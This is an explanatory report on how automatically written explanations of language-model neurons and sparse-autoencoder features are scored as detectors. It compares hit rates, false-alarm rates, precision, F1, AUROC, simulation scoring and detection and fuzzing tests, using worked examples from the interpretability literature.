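# Scoring feature explanations as detectors: hit rates, false-alarm rates and what they predict

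## What it means to treat a feature explanation as a detector

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes many numbers for each token before predicting the next one. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers stand for, often by picking one, looking at the text where it is high, and writing a short explanation, such as "Arabic script" or "the word stop after a negation". That explanation can be wrong. Treating it as a detector means using it to predict where the number will be above zero and where it won't, on text that wasn't used to write the explanation, and then counting the mistakes.

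### Neurons, features and activations

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, takes one value on each token, called its activation. Many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, a mix that no short label would fit. A common hypothesis is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is represented by its own combination of neurons and each neuron helps represent several concepts.

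Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the mixing. An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer, and researchers train it on a language model's internal state, the list of numbers x that some layer holds for some token. The encoder half expands x into a far longer list of activations. The decoder half then rebuilds x from them as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, d₁ is the direction of feature 1, and f₁(x) is the activation of feature 1 on that token, which is never negative. Training favors a faithful reconstruction and limits how many features are active at once. Some designs impose this limit with a penalty. The TopK design of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

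SAE activations are very sparse. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, so the average feature in the smallest SAE was active on less than 0.03 percent of tokens. From here on, "feature" means an SAE feature or, in studies of neurons, a neuron.

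### One model explains, another scores

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so researchers use language models. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that later work followed. GPT-4 was given passages along with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. According to OpenAI's announcement, the work covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Over 1,000 neurons got an explanation that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

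Later work keeps the two roles, now called explainer and scorer. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) run a language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens and record where each feature is active. They show the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens highlighted and their strengths listed, and ask for a concise description. At their prices, writing explanations for a million features costs about $200. The scorer gets the description and a set of passages, and has to identify the passages on which the feature is active. In their main comparisons, the set contains 100 passages where the feature is active and 100 where it isn't.

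*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a recent example. Two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, each write one-sentence feature descriptions and test the other's. They write from one set of articles and test on another. Each test contains up to 50 passages on which the feature is active, from weakly to strongly, and 50 random passages on which it is inactive. There are also up to 50 harder passages, on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active.

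The scorer never sees the true activations, so it is supposed to learn about the feature only from the explanation. A low score can therefore mean a bad explanation, a weak scorer, or a feature that no short phrase describes. Bricken and colleagues had a similar problem with a feature for DNA sequences. The label "DNA" was fine, but their automatic check accepted only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G. When the feature fired on "TGG AGT", the check counted the text as something other than DNA because it contained a space.

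### Mostly zeros, many weak activations, a few strong ones

On a large body of text, nearly all of a typical feature's activations are exactly zero. Of the rest, many are weak, and activations become rarer as their strength increases. The share of text with nonzero activations varies widely from feature to feature. Paulo and colleagues put active contexts at under 0.01 percent of the total for an SAE feature, while Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, found firing rates that ranged over many orders of magnitude.

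The text that activates a feature changes with the strength of the activation. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activate an Arabic script feature studied by Bricken and colleagues. That share ranges from 25 percent where the feature is barely active to 98 percent where it is strongly active. The Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found behaves similarly. At full strength, essentially every passage refers to the bridge, while weaker activations include passages about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. Sometimes the text at the weak end has no visible connection to the text at the strong end. A feature reported by Quirke and colleagues, from a close relative of an SAE, fires inside documentation strings in Python code across its top seven activation deciles (tenths of its nonzero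 activations, ranked by strength). In the bottom three, it fires on assorted text that isn't code.

Nobody is sure why explanations fit weak activations less well than strong ones. Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Activation strength may encode the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how close the input is to the concept's central examples. The SAE may have learned a slightly wrong direction, or other features may interfere. The explanation may also be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low strength.

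A feature's strongest activations alone are a bad basis for a label. An explainer shown only the strongest passages will describe only those, and its description will pass if the test passages are also the strongest ones. "Arabic script" would catch 98 percent of the cases in such a test but 81 percent in a fair one, and the gap could be much larger for a feature whose weaker activations are messier. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until one checks their weaker activations. Top examples can therefore inflate an explanation's score and hide polysemanticity, the problem SAEs are meant to solve.

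Strong activations deserve more attention than weak ones if the question is what a feature mostly does to the model's output. They have larger effects on the output, and Templeton and colleagues report that rounding very weak activations down to zero doesn't substantially increase the SAE's reconstruction error. (The link between strength and effect is close to exact in the one-layer model that Bricken's team used, but the team says that for deeper models it rests on heuristic arguments.) Weak activations still matter if somebody plans to treat "the feature is active" as evidence about the text, because each of them would then count as evidence. A researcher who thinks the weak ones are noise can set a cutoff above zero, and the explanation then has to predict when the activation exceeds that cutoff.

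Active examples also cannot show where a feature stays inactive, even if they are sampled more evenly. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes a feature whose active examples are all harmful requests. The feature might fire on harmful requests in general, but the examples are equally compatible with one that fires on only a small, arbitrary subset of them. Only text that fits the label but leaves the feature at zero can distinguish these two cases.

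### Hits, misses and false alarms

The 2023 paper *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reads an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on "all and only" the strings that refer to some concept. If "all" fails, there is text that fits the explanation and leaves the neuron inactive. If "only" fails, the neuron fires on text that the explanation doesn't cover. Cross the two questions and every context falls into one of four cells:

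| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation says active** | Hit (true positive, TP) | False alarm (false positive, FP) |
| **Explanation says inactive** | Miss (false negative, FN) | Correct rejection (true negative, TN) |

Reducing a feature to yes or no discards information about how strongly it activates. Paulo and colleagues argue that this loss is small for SAE features. Because the activation is zero nearly everywhere, a predictor could capture most of the variance with just two outputs, zero where it predicts the feature is inactive and the feature's mean nonzero activation where it predicts the feature is active. How well this holds depends on how widely a given feature's nonzero activations vary. They therefore want an explanation to separate active from inactive contexts first, and leave predicting the strength of activation for later.

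The standard example of the two errors comes from GPT-2. Leo Gao, who co-wrote the 2023 OpenAI paper, found a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and noticed that the automatic explanations were too broad. Gao and colleagues report that an explanation covering every "stop" still gets a high score. In a 2024 post, EleutherAI, an open-source research group, added an example of an explanation that is too narrow because it mentions "stop" only after "don't" and misses "won't stop".

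In an invented example, the word "stop" occurs 1,000 times in a million tokens, and a feature fires only on the 100 uses that follow a negation. The broad explanation is "the word stop". The narrow explanation names only some of the negations, so it catches 60 of the 100 firings and raises no false alarms. The base rate, the share of all tokens on which the feature is active, is 100 in a million, or 0.01 percent.

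| Measure | Formula | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits and misses | TP, FN | 100 and 0 | 60 and 40 |
| False alarms | FP | 900 | 0 |
| Correct rejections | TN | 999,000 | 999,900 |
| Hit rate (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.09% | 0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 10% | 100% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all tokens | 99.91% | 99.996% |
| Balanced accuracy | (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2 | above 0.999 | 0.80 |
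| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.18 | 0.75 |

Plain accuracy is misleading here because correct rejections far outnumber all other outcomes. An explanation that says the feature never fires would score 99.99 percent, higher than the broad explanation. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving active and inactive tokens equal weight as groups, regardless of how many there are of each. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, corrects for it by ignoring correct rejections.

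Balanced accuracy ranks the broad explanation far above the narrow one, and F1 does the reverse. The disagreement comes entirely from the broad explanation's 900 false alarms. Balanced accuracy uses the false-alarm rate, which is only about 0.09 percent because it divides those 900 by 999,900 inactive tokens. F1 uses precision, which is only 10 percent because there are 100 hits and 900 false alarms. Both calculations are correct. A person who reads "the word stop" and expects the feature to fire at the next "stop" will be wrong nine times in ten, as the precision indicates. A person who uses the narrow explanation will miss 40 percent of the firings, which F1 penalizes fairly lightly.

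Real explanations can also have much higher precision than recall. Gao and colleagues generated explanations in the form of short word patterns, and one had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, close to the invented narrow case. Another scored poorly on both, with a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

Precision has an awkward property that the hit rate and the false-alarm rate lack: it depends on the base rate. Write b for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, and

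precision = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F).

When b is 0.01 percent, the broad explanation has a precision of 10 percent. But test sets are often half active tokens and half random inactive ones. On such a set, b is one half, and the same explanation's precision rises to 99.9 percent. Its F1 rises above 0.99, past the narrow explanation's 0.75, so the F1 ranking reverses even though the feature and both explanations are the same.

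Quirke and colleagues report F1 because accuracy misleads when a feature is mostly inactive. That is a sound reason, but they compute F1 on 50 active passages and 50 random inactive ones, so the test doesn't reflect how rare the feature is. Testing on passages instead of single tokens helps somewhat, since a longer random passage has more chances to contain a stray "stop". One of their features earned perfect scores under an explanation about the verb "search" and its variants, but when they looked closely at the passages, they found several uses of those words on which it did not fire. They suggest choosing inactive passages that resemble the active ones. In the invented example, that would mean testing on some of the 900 ordinary uses of "stop", where the broad explanation fails every time.

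### Detectors that answer in degrees

A scorer often gives a graded answer, such as a probability that the feature is active. Turning that answer into a yes or no requires a threshold, and each threshold gives a different trade-off between misses and false alarms. Two kinds of curve show the results for every threshold.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen active context scores higher than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports this measure.

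The precision-recall curve plots precision against the hit rate. The area under it (AUPRC) is computed by lowering the threshold step by step, multiplying each gain in hit rate by the precision at that step, and adding up the products. Random guessing gives an area roughly equal to the base rate, so an AUPRC of 0.5 is no better than chance on an evenly split test set but far better than chance for a feature that fires on one token in ten thousand.

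A yes-or-no detector is a special case with two possible scores, so both areas can be computed for the "stop" example. AUROC then equals balanced accuracy exactly, which is above 0.999 for the broad explanation and 0.80 for the narrow one. AUPRC is 0.10 for the broad explanation and 0.60 for the narrow one. The curves carry more information than a single threshold, but the two metrics still disagree about which explanation is better. AUROC measures false alarms relative to the number of inactive contexts, while AUPRC measures them relative to the number of hits. For rare features, inactive contexts far outnumber hits, so the same false alarms can lower AUPRC much more than AUROC.

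### A trap in the names

So far, the explanation has been the predictor and the feature's activity the truth. It is equally valid to treat the presence of the concept as the truth and measure how well the feature detects it, as much of the literature does. The four cells keep their contents, but misses and false alarms swap, and several other names refer to different quantities as a result.

| What the number measures | Explanation as predictor | Feature as predictor |
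|---|---|---|
| Of the contexts where the feature is active, the share that fit the explanation | Hit rate, recall, sensitivity | Precision (some papers write "specificity") |
| Of the contexts that fit the explanation, the share where the feature is active | Precision | Recall, sensitivity |

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) explains the swap and calls the choice of direction arbitrary. It is, but results are easy to misread because "sensitivity" is used in both directions. When Paulo and colleagues say that explanations written from top examples have lower sensitivity, they mean that those explanations miss more activations. When Bricken and colleagues discuss the sensitivity of their Arabic feature, they mean how reliably it fires on Arabic text. For instance, it doesn't fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature does.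 With the explanation as predictor, each of those instances is a false alarm and lowers precision.

In statistics, "specificity" means one minus the false-alarm rate, but Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues use it for the share of a feature's activations on which the concept is present. The 81 percent they report as specificity for Arabic script is therefore the hit rate of the explanation "Arabic script". Tian and colleagues define feature sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on text similar to its active examples. This is closest to precision, although they have a language model imitate the examples directly, without a written explanation. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data with known true features, also treats the SAE feature as the predictor, and defines "precision" as the share of an SAE feature's firings on which the matching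 true feature is present.

Swapping the predictor and the truth leaves F1 and accuracy unchanged but changes balanced accuracy, AUROC and AUPRC. With the feature as predictor, the balanced accuracy of the broad "stop" explanation drops from above 0.999 to 0.55, and that of the narrow one rises from 0.80 to nearly 1. A reader therefore can't tell which explanation a paper's balanced accuracy would favour without checking which side was treated as the truth.

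The rest of this report treats the explanation as the prediction and the feature's activity as the truth, whatever terms a paper uses. A feature is "active" when its activation is above zero, unless a study uses a higher cutoff.

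## Predicting activation strength token by token: simulation scoring

The scoring method that OpenAI published in May 2023 tests predictions of how strongly a neuron activates on every token, not just whether it is active. It is called simulation scoring because the explanation and the scorer together simulate the neuron.

### From activations to a short explanation

The team ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) over text excerpts and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, of which GPT-4 saw the five with the neuron's highest activations. The course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*, give 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. Either way, GPT-4 wrote its explanation from less than 0.05% of the text.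 The team also tried random excerpts, but excerpts with strong activations led to better explanations.

GPT-4 received the activations as whole numbers from 0 to 10, with 10 for the highest value the neuron had ever reached and 0 for anything negative. GPT-2's neurons, unlike SAE features, can have negative activations. The prompt listed one token per line with its number. In one worked example, the sentence is "the sense of togetherness in our town is strong", and "together" has a 3, "ness" a 7, "town" a 1 and everything else a 0. The example's explanation is that the neuron finds phrases related to community. If fewer than a fifth of an excerpt's tokens had nonzero values, the prompt repeated those tokens in a separate list, which helped GPT-4 focus on them.

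### Reading out a number for every token

As scorer, or "simulator" in OpenAI's terms, GPT-4 had to give each token of an excerpt a number from 0 to 10. The team didn't just take the likeliest number. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they took the probabilities of the eleven numbers, rescaled them to add up to 1, and computed the expected value:

s = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + … + 10·p(10)

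If the simulator puts 10 percent on 0, 70 percent on 1 and 20 percent on 2, the simulated activation is 1.1.

There are two ways to get these probabilities. The token-by-token method uses a separate prompt to predict each token's activation from the text up to that token, so a 64-token excerpt takes 64 prompts. The all-at-once method uses a single prompt that lists every token followed by the word "unknown" in place of its activation. In the worked examples earlier in the prompt, the entries switch from "unknown" to real numbers at a random point, so a number is always a plausible next entry. A language model computes next-token probabilities at every position in its input, so the team could look up the probabilities of 0 to 10 at each "unknown" without having the simulator generate any text. One pass gives all 64 predictions, and the prompt contains none of the excerpt's true activations.

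Both ways require the simulator's token probabilities, which companies don't always provide. Lee and colleagues couldn't get them for GPT-4, so they used a version of GPT-3.5 as their simulator instead.

### One correlation over all tokens

Write aₜ for the true activation on token t and sₜ for the simulated one, with ā and s̄ for their means. The score is the Pearson correlation,

ρ = Σ(sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √[ Σ(sₜ − s̄)² · Σ(aₜ − ā)² ]

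where the sums run over every token of every test passage, pooled together. Pooling is different from computing a correlation for each passage and averaging. A passage on which the neuron stays at zero has no correlation of its own, because its true activations don't vary. In the pool its zeros still count, and a simulator that predicts activity there loses points.

A score of 1 means that the simulated activations track the true ones perfectly, and unrelated predictions score around 0. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so a simulator that predicts exactly half the true activation on every token still scores 1. A score of ρ means that, after the best linear rescaling, the simulated activations account for a share ρ² of the variance in the true ones. A score of 0.8 therefore corresponds to 64 percent of the variance, and a score of 0.7 to about half.

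### Why the test mixes the strongest passages with random ones

Most features fire too rarely to be scored on random text, which would be the natural test. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, ten random passages of 64 tokens have about a 6 percent chance of containing any activations (treating tokens as independent), and without one the correlation is undefined. Collecting ten activations would take about 100,000 tokens, or about 1,560 passages, and the simulator would have to process all of them for this one feature.

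Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that simulating 100,000 features on a single context of 4,096 tokens, with one query per feature per token, would cost $12,500 to $25,000. At that rate, 100,000 tokens cost $3 to $6 per feature. Predicting all the tokens' activations at once costs less, but a researcher with millions of features still can't afford to run simulations on text where each feature is mostly inactive.

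OpenAI reported scores on a mix of the neuron's strongest excerpts and random ones, called top-and-random sampling, alongside scores on random excerpts alone. Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason for the mix. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation that covers its whole range, and OpenAI's researchers wanted to know whether their method would work if somebody solved polysemanticity. But the mix makes the score narrower than it looks. OpenAI says a score of 0.8 means that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior".

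### What the 2023 study found

Scores were mostly low. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10 of the model, and say that scores fell in deeper layers and dropped sharply in larger subject models. According to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 percent. Lee and colleagues also found low scores when they reran the pipeline with GPT-4 as explainer and GPT-3.5 as simulator. Random neurons averaged 0.12. Neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data averaged only 0.23, partly because the simulator was weaker, and probably also because neurons selected for high scores on a noisy measure tend to score lower when tested again.

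OpenAI raised simulation scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to an explanation and having it revise the explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Larger explainer models also scored higher. The biggest gain came from explaining directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, instead of single neurons. The team started with a random direction in layer 10, explained it, simulated its activations, adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulated values, and repeated these steps. The resulting directions averaged 0.718 on top-and-random excerpts, higher than about 98.5 percent of neurons. This was early evidence that neurons are a poor unit to explain, but it is weaker than it appears because the procedure optimized the same score used to judge the directions.

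People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 and were also better simulators. The team also showed people the same highlighted excerpts as the simulator and had them rank five explanations of each neuron. They tended to prefer the explanations with higher scores. This agreement mattered because the same model wrote the explanations and ran the simulations, so an explanation could in principle have scored well by carrying a meaning that only the model understood. The agreement doesn't show that the explanations hold on other text, since the raters saw only the top-and-random excerpts.

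An explanation can look right to people viewing a neuron's activations and still be a poor guide to where the neuron fires. In the prompt-tuning paper, five of its authors rated GPT-4's explanations for neurons from the group that OpenAI had scored above 0.35. They gave explanations from the original prompt an average of 4.4 out of 5, while the average simulation score for that group was the 0.23 mentioned above.

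A more demanding check was ablation, which means overwriting a neuron's activations while the model runs. The team replaced the true activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They compared this with the change from fixing the neuron at its mean value:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

Here D is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's original output and its output after the replacement, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. A score of 1 means that the replacement left the output unchanged, and 0 means that the simulated values did no better than a constant. On average, ablation scores rose with correlation scores, so OpenAI used the correlation for most of the paper because it takes much less compute. But explanations with a correlation of 0.9 had an average ablation score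 of only about 0.6 on top-and-random excerpts and 0.3 on random ones. So on ordinary text, the simulated values from these explanations still disrupted the output about 70 percent as much as the constant did.

The authors were candid about other limits. Neurons may be too complicated for a short phrase, or may represent concepts that people have no words for. The explanations concern only the text that activates a neuron and ignore what the neuron does next. A neuron that fires on periods could be predicting a capital letter or counting sentences, and both would get the same explanation and the same score. Even a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation, which may break down on unusual text. And most of the neurons with high scores were, in the authors' view, "not very interesting". (Simple rules can also outscore GPT-4's simulator, which raises the question of how much the explanation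 contributes.)

### From neurons to SAE features

Researchers soon applied the method to SAEs. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites two groups that did so in 2023, Hoagy Cunningham's group and Bricken's group at Anthropic. The Anthropic team used its own model, Claude, to explain features and predict their activations, and changed how it chose test passages.

Besides the strongest examples, the team looked at intervals across the whole activation range. Each interval consists of the examples whose activations are closest to one of several evenly spaced fractions of the feature's maximum. An explanation then has to fit examples at half strength and low strength as well as the strongest ones. This still oversamples text on which the feature fires, so the team weighted the test tokens to counteract the bias.

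Equal intervals of a feature's activation range can hold very different numbers of activations, unlike deciles, which each hold the same number. Suppose that 90 percent of a feature's activations are below a tenth of its maximum. Nine of its ten deciles then fall within the lowest of ten intervals. A test with equal numbers of passages from each interval would take only a tenth of its active passages from the interval that holds 90 percent of the activations. Such a test is much better than testing only the strongest activations, and it suits somebody who cares about strength, but it doesn't estimate how often the explanation is right when the feature is active.

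Claude predicted the activations of SAE features significantly better than those of neurons, and the team's human ratings showed the same difference. When people examined the activation intervals separately, the interpretation fit the stronger intervals better. The automated results contain a cluster of scores at exactly zero because Claude sometimes predicted the same value everywhere, usually zero. This leaves the correlation undefined, and the team recorded these cases as 0. A simulator that predicts no activity therefore gets the same score as one whose predictions are unrelated to the feature's activations.

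The team also tested whether the explanations could be used to predict a feature's effect on the model's output. They gave Claude an explanation and a token and asked whether the feature makes that token likely to come next. Half of the tokens were the ones the feature promotes most and half were random, so guessing would give 50 percent. Claude averaged 74 percent for features and 58 percent for neurons. This partly addresses OpenAI's caveat about periods, but only in a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output is unusually direct.

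Correlation scores are still used. Paulo and colleagues note that Anthropic applied simulation to features of Claude 3 Sonnet. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating language models to revise explanations based on how a neuron actually responds, and reports higher activation correlations than single-pass methods.

### Why broad explanations score well

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues objected in 2024 that simulation scoring favors recall over precision, citing the "don't stop" neuron. EleutherAI made the same objection and added that randomly drawn counterexamples are a weak test of precision. EleutherAI argues that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become rarer and more specific.

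The problem seems to be the sampling rather than the correlation, as the invented "stop" feature from the previous section illustrates. In a million tokens, the broad explanation had 100 hits and 900 false alarms, and the narrow one had 60 hits and no false alarms. Suppose a simulator predicts 1 where the explanation applies and 0 elsewhere, and every true activation is equally strong. Suppose also that a top-and-random test uses 25 passages with one activation each and 25 random passages, all 64 tokens long. At the natural rate, those 50 passages will contain about three ordinary uses of "stop".

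| Correlation measured on | Broad explanation | Narrow explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The full million tokens | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| 25 strong and 25 random passages | 0.94 | 0.77 |

On the full text, the narrow explanation scores much higher by correlation, because the broad explanation's 900 false alarms greatly reduce its score. On the mixed test, the broad explanation scores much higher, because it has 25 hits and only three false alarms there. Oikarinen and colleagues also distinguish the two methods using formal checks, which correlation passes and top-and-random sampling fails.

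"Stop" is a common word, so at least a few false alarms turn up. Many false alarms are too rare for that. Take an explanation that wrongly predicts activity on 0.1 percent of inactive passages. The probability that 25 random passages contain at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999²⁵ ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 percent. In 39 tests out of 40, the random passages will show no fault at all. Yet if the feature is active in one passage in 10,000 and the explanation catches every case, its precision on natural text is only about 9 percent. A tester would need roughly 3,000 random passages for a 95 percent chance of seeing a single false alarm. Adding a few more random passages won't fix this.

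Vague wording probably makes this problem worse. Atkinson and Feucht report the criticism that many of the best-performing explanations are extremely vague. The simulator can interpret a vague explanation to fit whatever stands out in a strongly activating passage, and the random passages rarely contain anything that would show that this interpretation is too loose.

### Strength and exact position

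Simulation does measure two things that a yes-or-no test on whole passages can't, namely which token the feature fires on and how strongly. The sentence about togetherness, with its activations of 3, 7 and 1 on 11 tokens, shows how much each matters to the score:

| Prediction | Tokens caught | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| "together", "ness" and "town", all equally strong | 3 of 3 | 0.78 |
| "ness" alone | 1 of 3 | 0.91 |
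| "in" alone, one token after "ness" | 0 of 3 | −0.15 |

The last prediction is off by a single token and does worse than chance, though it would pass a test of whether the neuron is active anywhere in the sentence. This precision about position may be unnecessary for a feature that responds to a general topic, but it's essential for one that fires on a particular word in a particular construction. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* argues for keeping activation strength as well, on the grounds that reducing activations to yes or no loses information, and proposes explanations that predict a graded value.

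The first two rows of the table show a weakness of simulation scoring. A prediction that catches every active token scores lower than one that misses two out of three, because the first prediction gets the relative strengths wrong. Correlation depends mostly on the large values, so an explanation can miss most of a feature's weak activations with little effect on its score, even when the test passages include them. To learn how often the feature fires without the explanation predicting it, a researcher has to count the misses directly. Yes-or-no tests do that at a much lower price per feature, and their scores mostly agree with simulation scores.

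## Yes-or-no tests on natural text, from the strongest activations to the weakest

Paulo and colleagues want an explanation to work as a binary classifier. A scorer reads the explanation and sorts passages into those where the feature is active and those where it isn't, without predicting how strong the activation is. This takes little enough compute that a researcher can test weak activations as well as strong ones.

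### What a yes or no leaves out

Statisticians often model quantities that are mostly zero in two parts, one for whether the value is zero and one for its size when it isn't. Paulo and colleagues apply this idea to SAE features. They argue that because activations are so rare, a predictor with just two outputs could capture most of the variance.

Rarity isn't really what makes this true. Suppose a feature is active on a share b of tokens, and its nonzero activations have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its total variance is b(1 − b)μ² + bσ², and a perfect two-output predictor captures everything except bσ². When b is small, the captured share is about

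μ² / (μ² + σ²)

and b has dropped out. The share is 80 percent if σ is half of μ. It is only 50 percent if the two are equal, as they are in an exponential distribution, with its many weak values and few strong ones. For some features, then, a yes-or-no test ignores a lot of variation. The better argument for it is that it counts missed weak activations, which barely affect a correlation.

### What the scorer sees and how it answers

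In detection scoring, the scorer gets the explanation, a few worked examples and five passages in shuffled order. It returns a list with a 1 for each passage that has the described property and a 0 for each that doesn't. One worked example uses an explanation about American football positions, specifically the tight end. A passage about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski gets a 1, and one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* gets a 0. (So does one about a defensive end, which is also a football position, so the right answers aren't always obvious from the wording.)

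The detection score is the share of correct answers. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, this equals balanced accuracy. EleutherAI's 2024 version used 50 active and 20 inactive passages, so it had to compute balanced accuracy explicitly. The scorer doesn't have to identify which token the feature fires on, so an explanation can score well even if it describes the right kind of text but the wrong word.

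Fuzzing tests whether an explanation identifies the right tokens within a passage. Double angle brackets mark some tokens in each passage, and the scorer says whether every marked token fits the explanation. In EleutherAI's version, all 70 passages activated the feature, seven from each decile. The researchers marked the active tokens in five of each seven. In the other two, they marked randomly chosen inactive tokens, matching the average number of active tokens per passage. A false alarm in fuzzing therefore means accepting the wrong tokens in a passage that activates the feature, whereas in detection it means accepting a passage that doesn't. EleutherAI reported that its scorer "utterly fails" on the wrongly marked passages, and suspected that the task was too hard for the scorer.

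Other fuzzing tests also use inactive passages. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes runs stored on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features. Each run has five inactive passages and 20 active ones, cut to 17 tokens with the strongest activation in the middle, so a scorer can infer the answer from the position without using the explanation.

Surprisal scoring uses a base model, one trained only to continue text. The prompt presents the explanation as a description of a list of sentences, and the passage x as one of those sentences. The explanation z is worth

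V(x) = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where z₀ is the stock description "Various unrelated sentences". V is high if knowing the explanation made the passage easier to predict. A good explanation should help more on active passages than on inactive ones, so the score is the AUROC of V.

Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. An encoder model with 400 million parameters turns the explanation and each passage into vectors, and the cosine similarity between them ranks the passages. The score is again an AUROC, so it needs no similarity cutoff. An encoder with 7 billion parameters didn't produce significantly better scores. Paulo and colleagues also propose a fifth score, for explanations of what a feature does to the model's output.

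### Ten passages from every decile

The main comparisons cover more than 500 features, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer. Each feature has 100 inactive test passages and ten active ones from each activation decile. Since every decile holds the same number of activations, the average over the ten deciles estimates the hit rate across all of the feature's activations, including weak ones. Ten passages are too few to measure the hit rate precisely for one decile of one feature, since a true rate of 70 percent could easily come out as 50 or 90, but the decile results are informative when averaged over many features.

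Paulo and colleagues used this test to compare ways of choosing the passages that the explainer sees. The features come from a 131,000-feature SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, and the scores are medians.

| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| A random sample of active passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
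| None (randomly assigned explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Explanations written from the strongest passages were better at rejecting inactive text but worse at catching activations, especially in the weak deciles. Explanations written from the whole range also did worse on weak activations, but their accuracy fell less. The differences in overall scores look small, and embedding scores even favor explanations written from the strongest passages. When a score averages hits and correct rejections, the two effects partly cancel. Such a score is also not very sensitive to misses at the weak end. An explanation that misses every passage in the three weakest deciles and makes no other mistake still gets 170 of 200 answers right, for a score of 0.85.

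Two features show how either choice can go wrong. For the first, the strongest passages led to an explanation about buffers, things that separate or protect other things, which scored 0.74 on detection. The explanation from the whole range of passages also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.93. For the second feature, the strongest passages led to an explanation about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89. Given the whole range, the explainer missed that pattern and described tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That explanation scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

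The buffer example also shows that a feature may not stand for a single concept even when its explanation has a high detection score. The better explanation predicts the feature well, but it lists several meanings that share little besides a string of letters.

Paulo and colleagues note that a test on only the strongest activations would have missed the trade-off. Papers still differ in which activations they test. *DECODE* (November 2026) takes five active passages from each of four strength levels and compares them with random inactive ones. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, July 2026) computes detection scores from the strongest passages and random inactive ones. Both papers report "detection", but only the *DECODE* score can fall because an explanation misses weak activations.

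Some features activate too rarely to be tested this way. Over the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues collected, about 30 percent of features in the 131,000-feature SAE activated at most 200 times, and 15 percent never activated. With text closer to the SAE's training data, those figures fell to 15 and 1 percent. Van der Ben and colleagues required ten active passages per feature, which excluded 51 percent of one model's features. Published averages therefore describe the more common features. The rarest features, whose precision suffers most from false alarms, are the most likely to be missing.

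### Keeping the two rates apart

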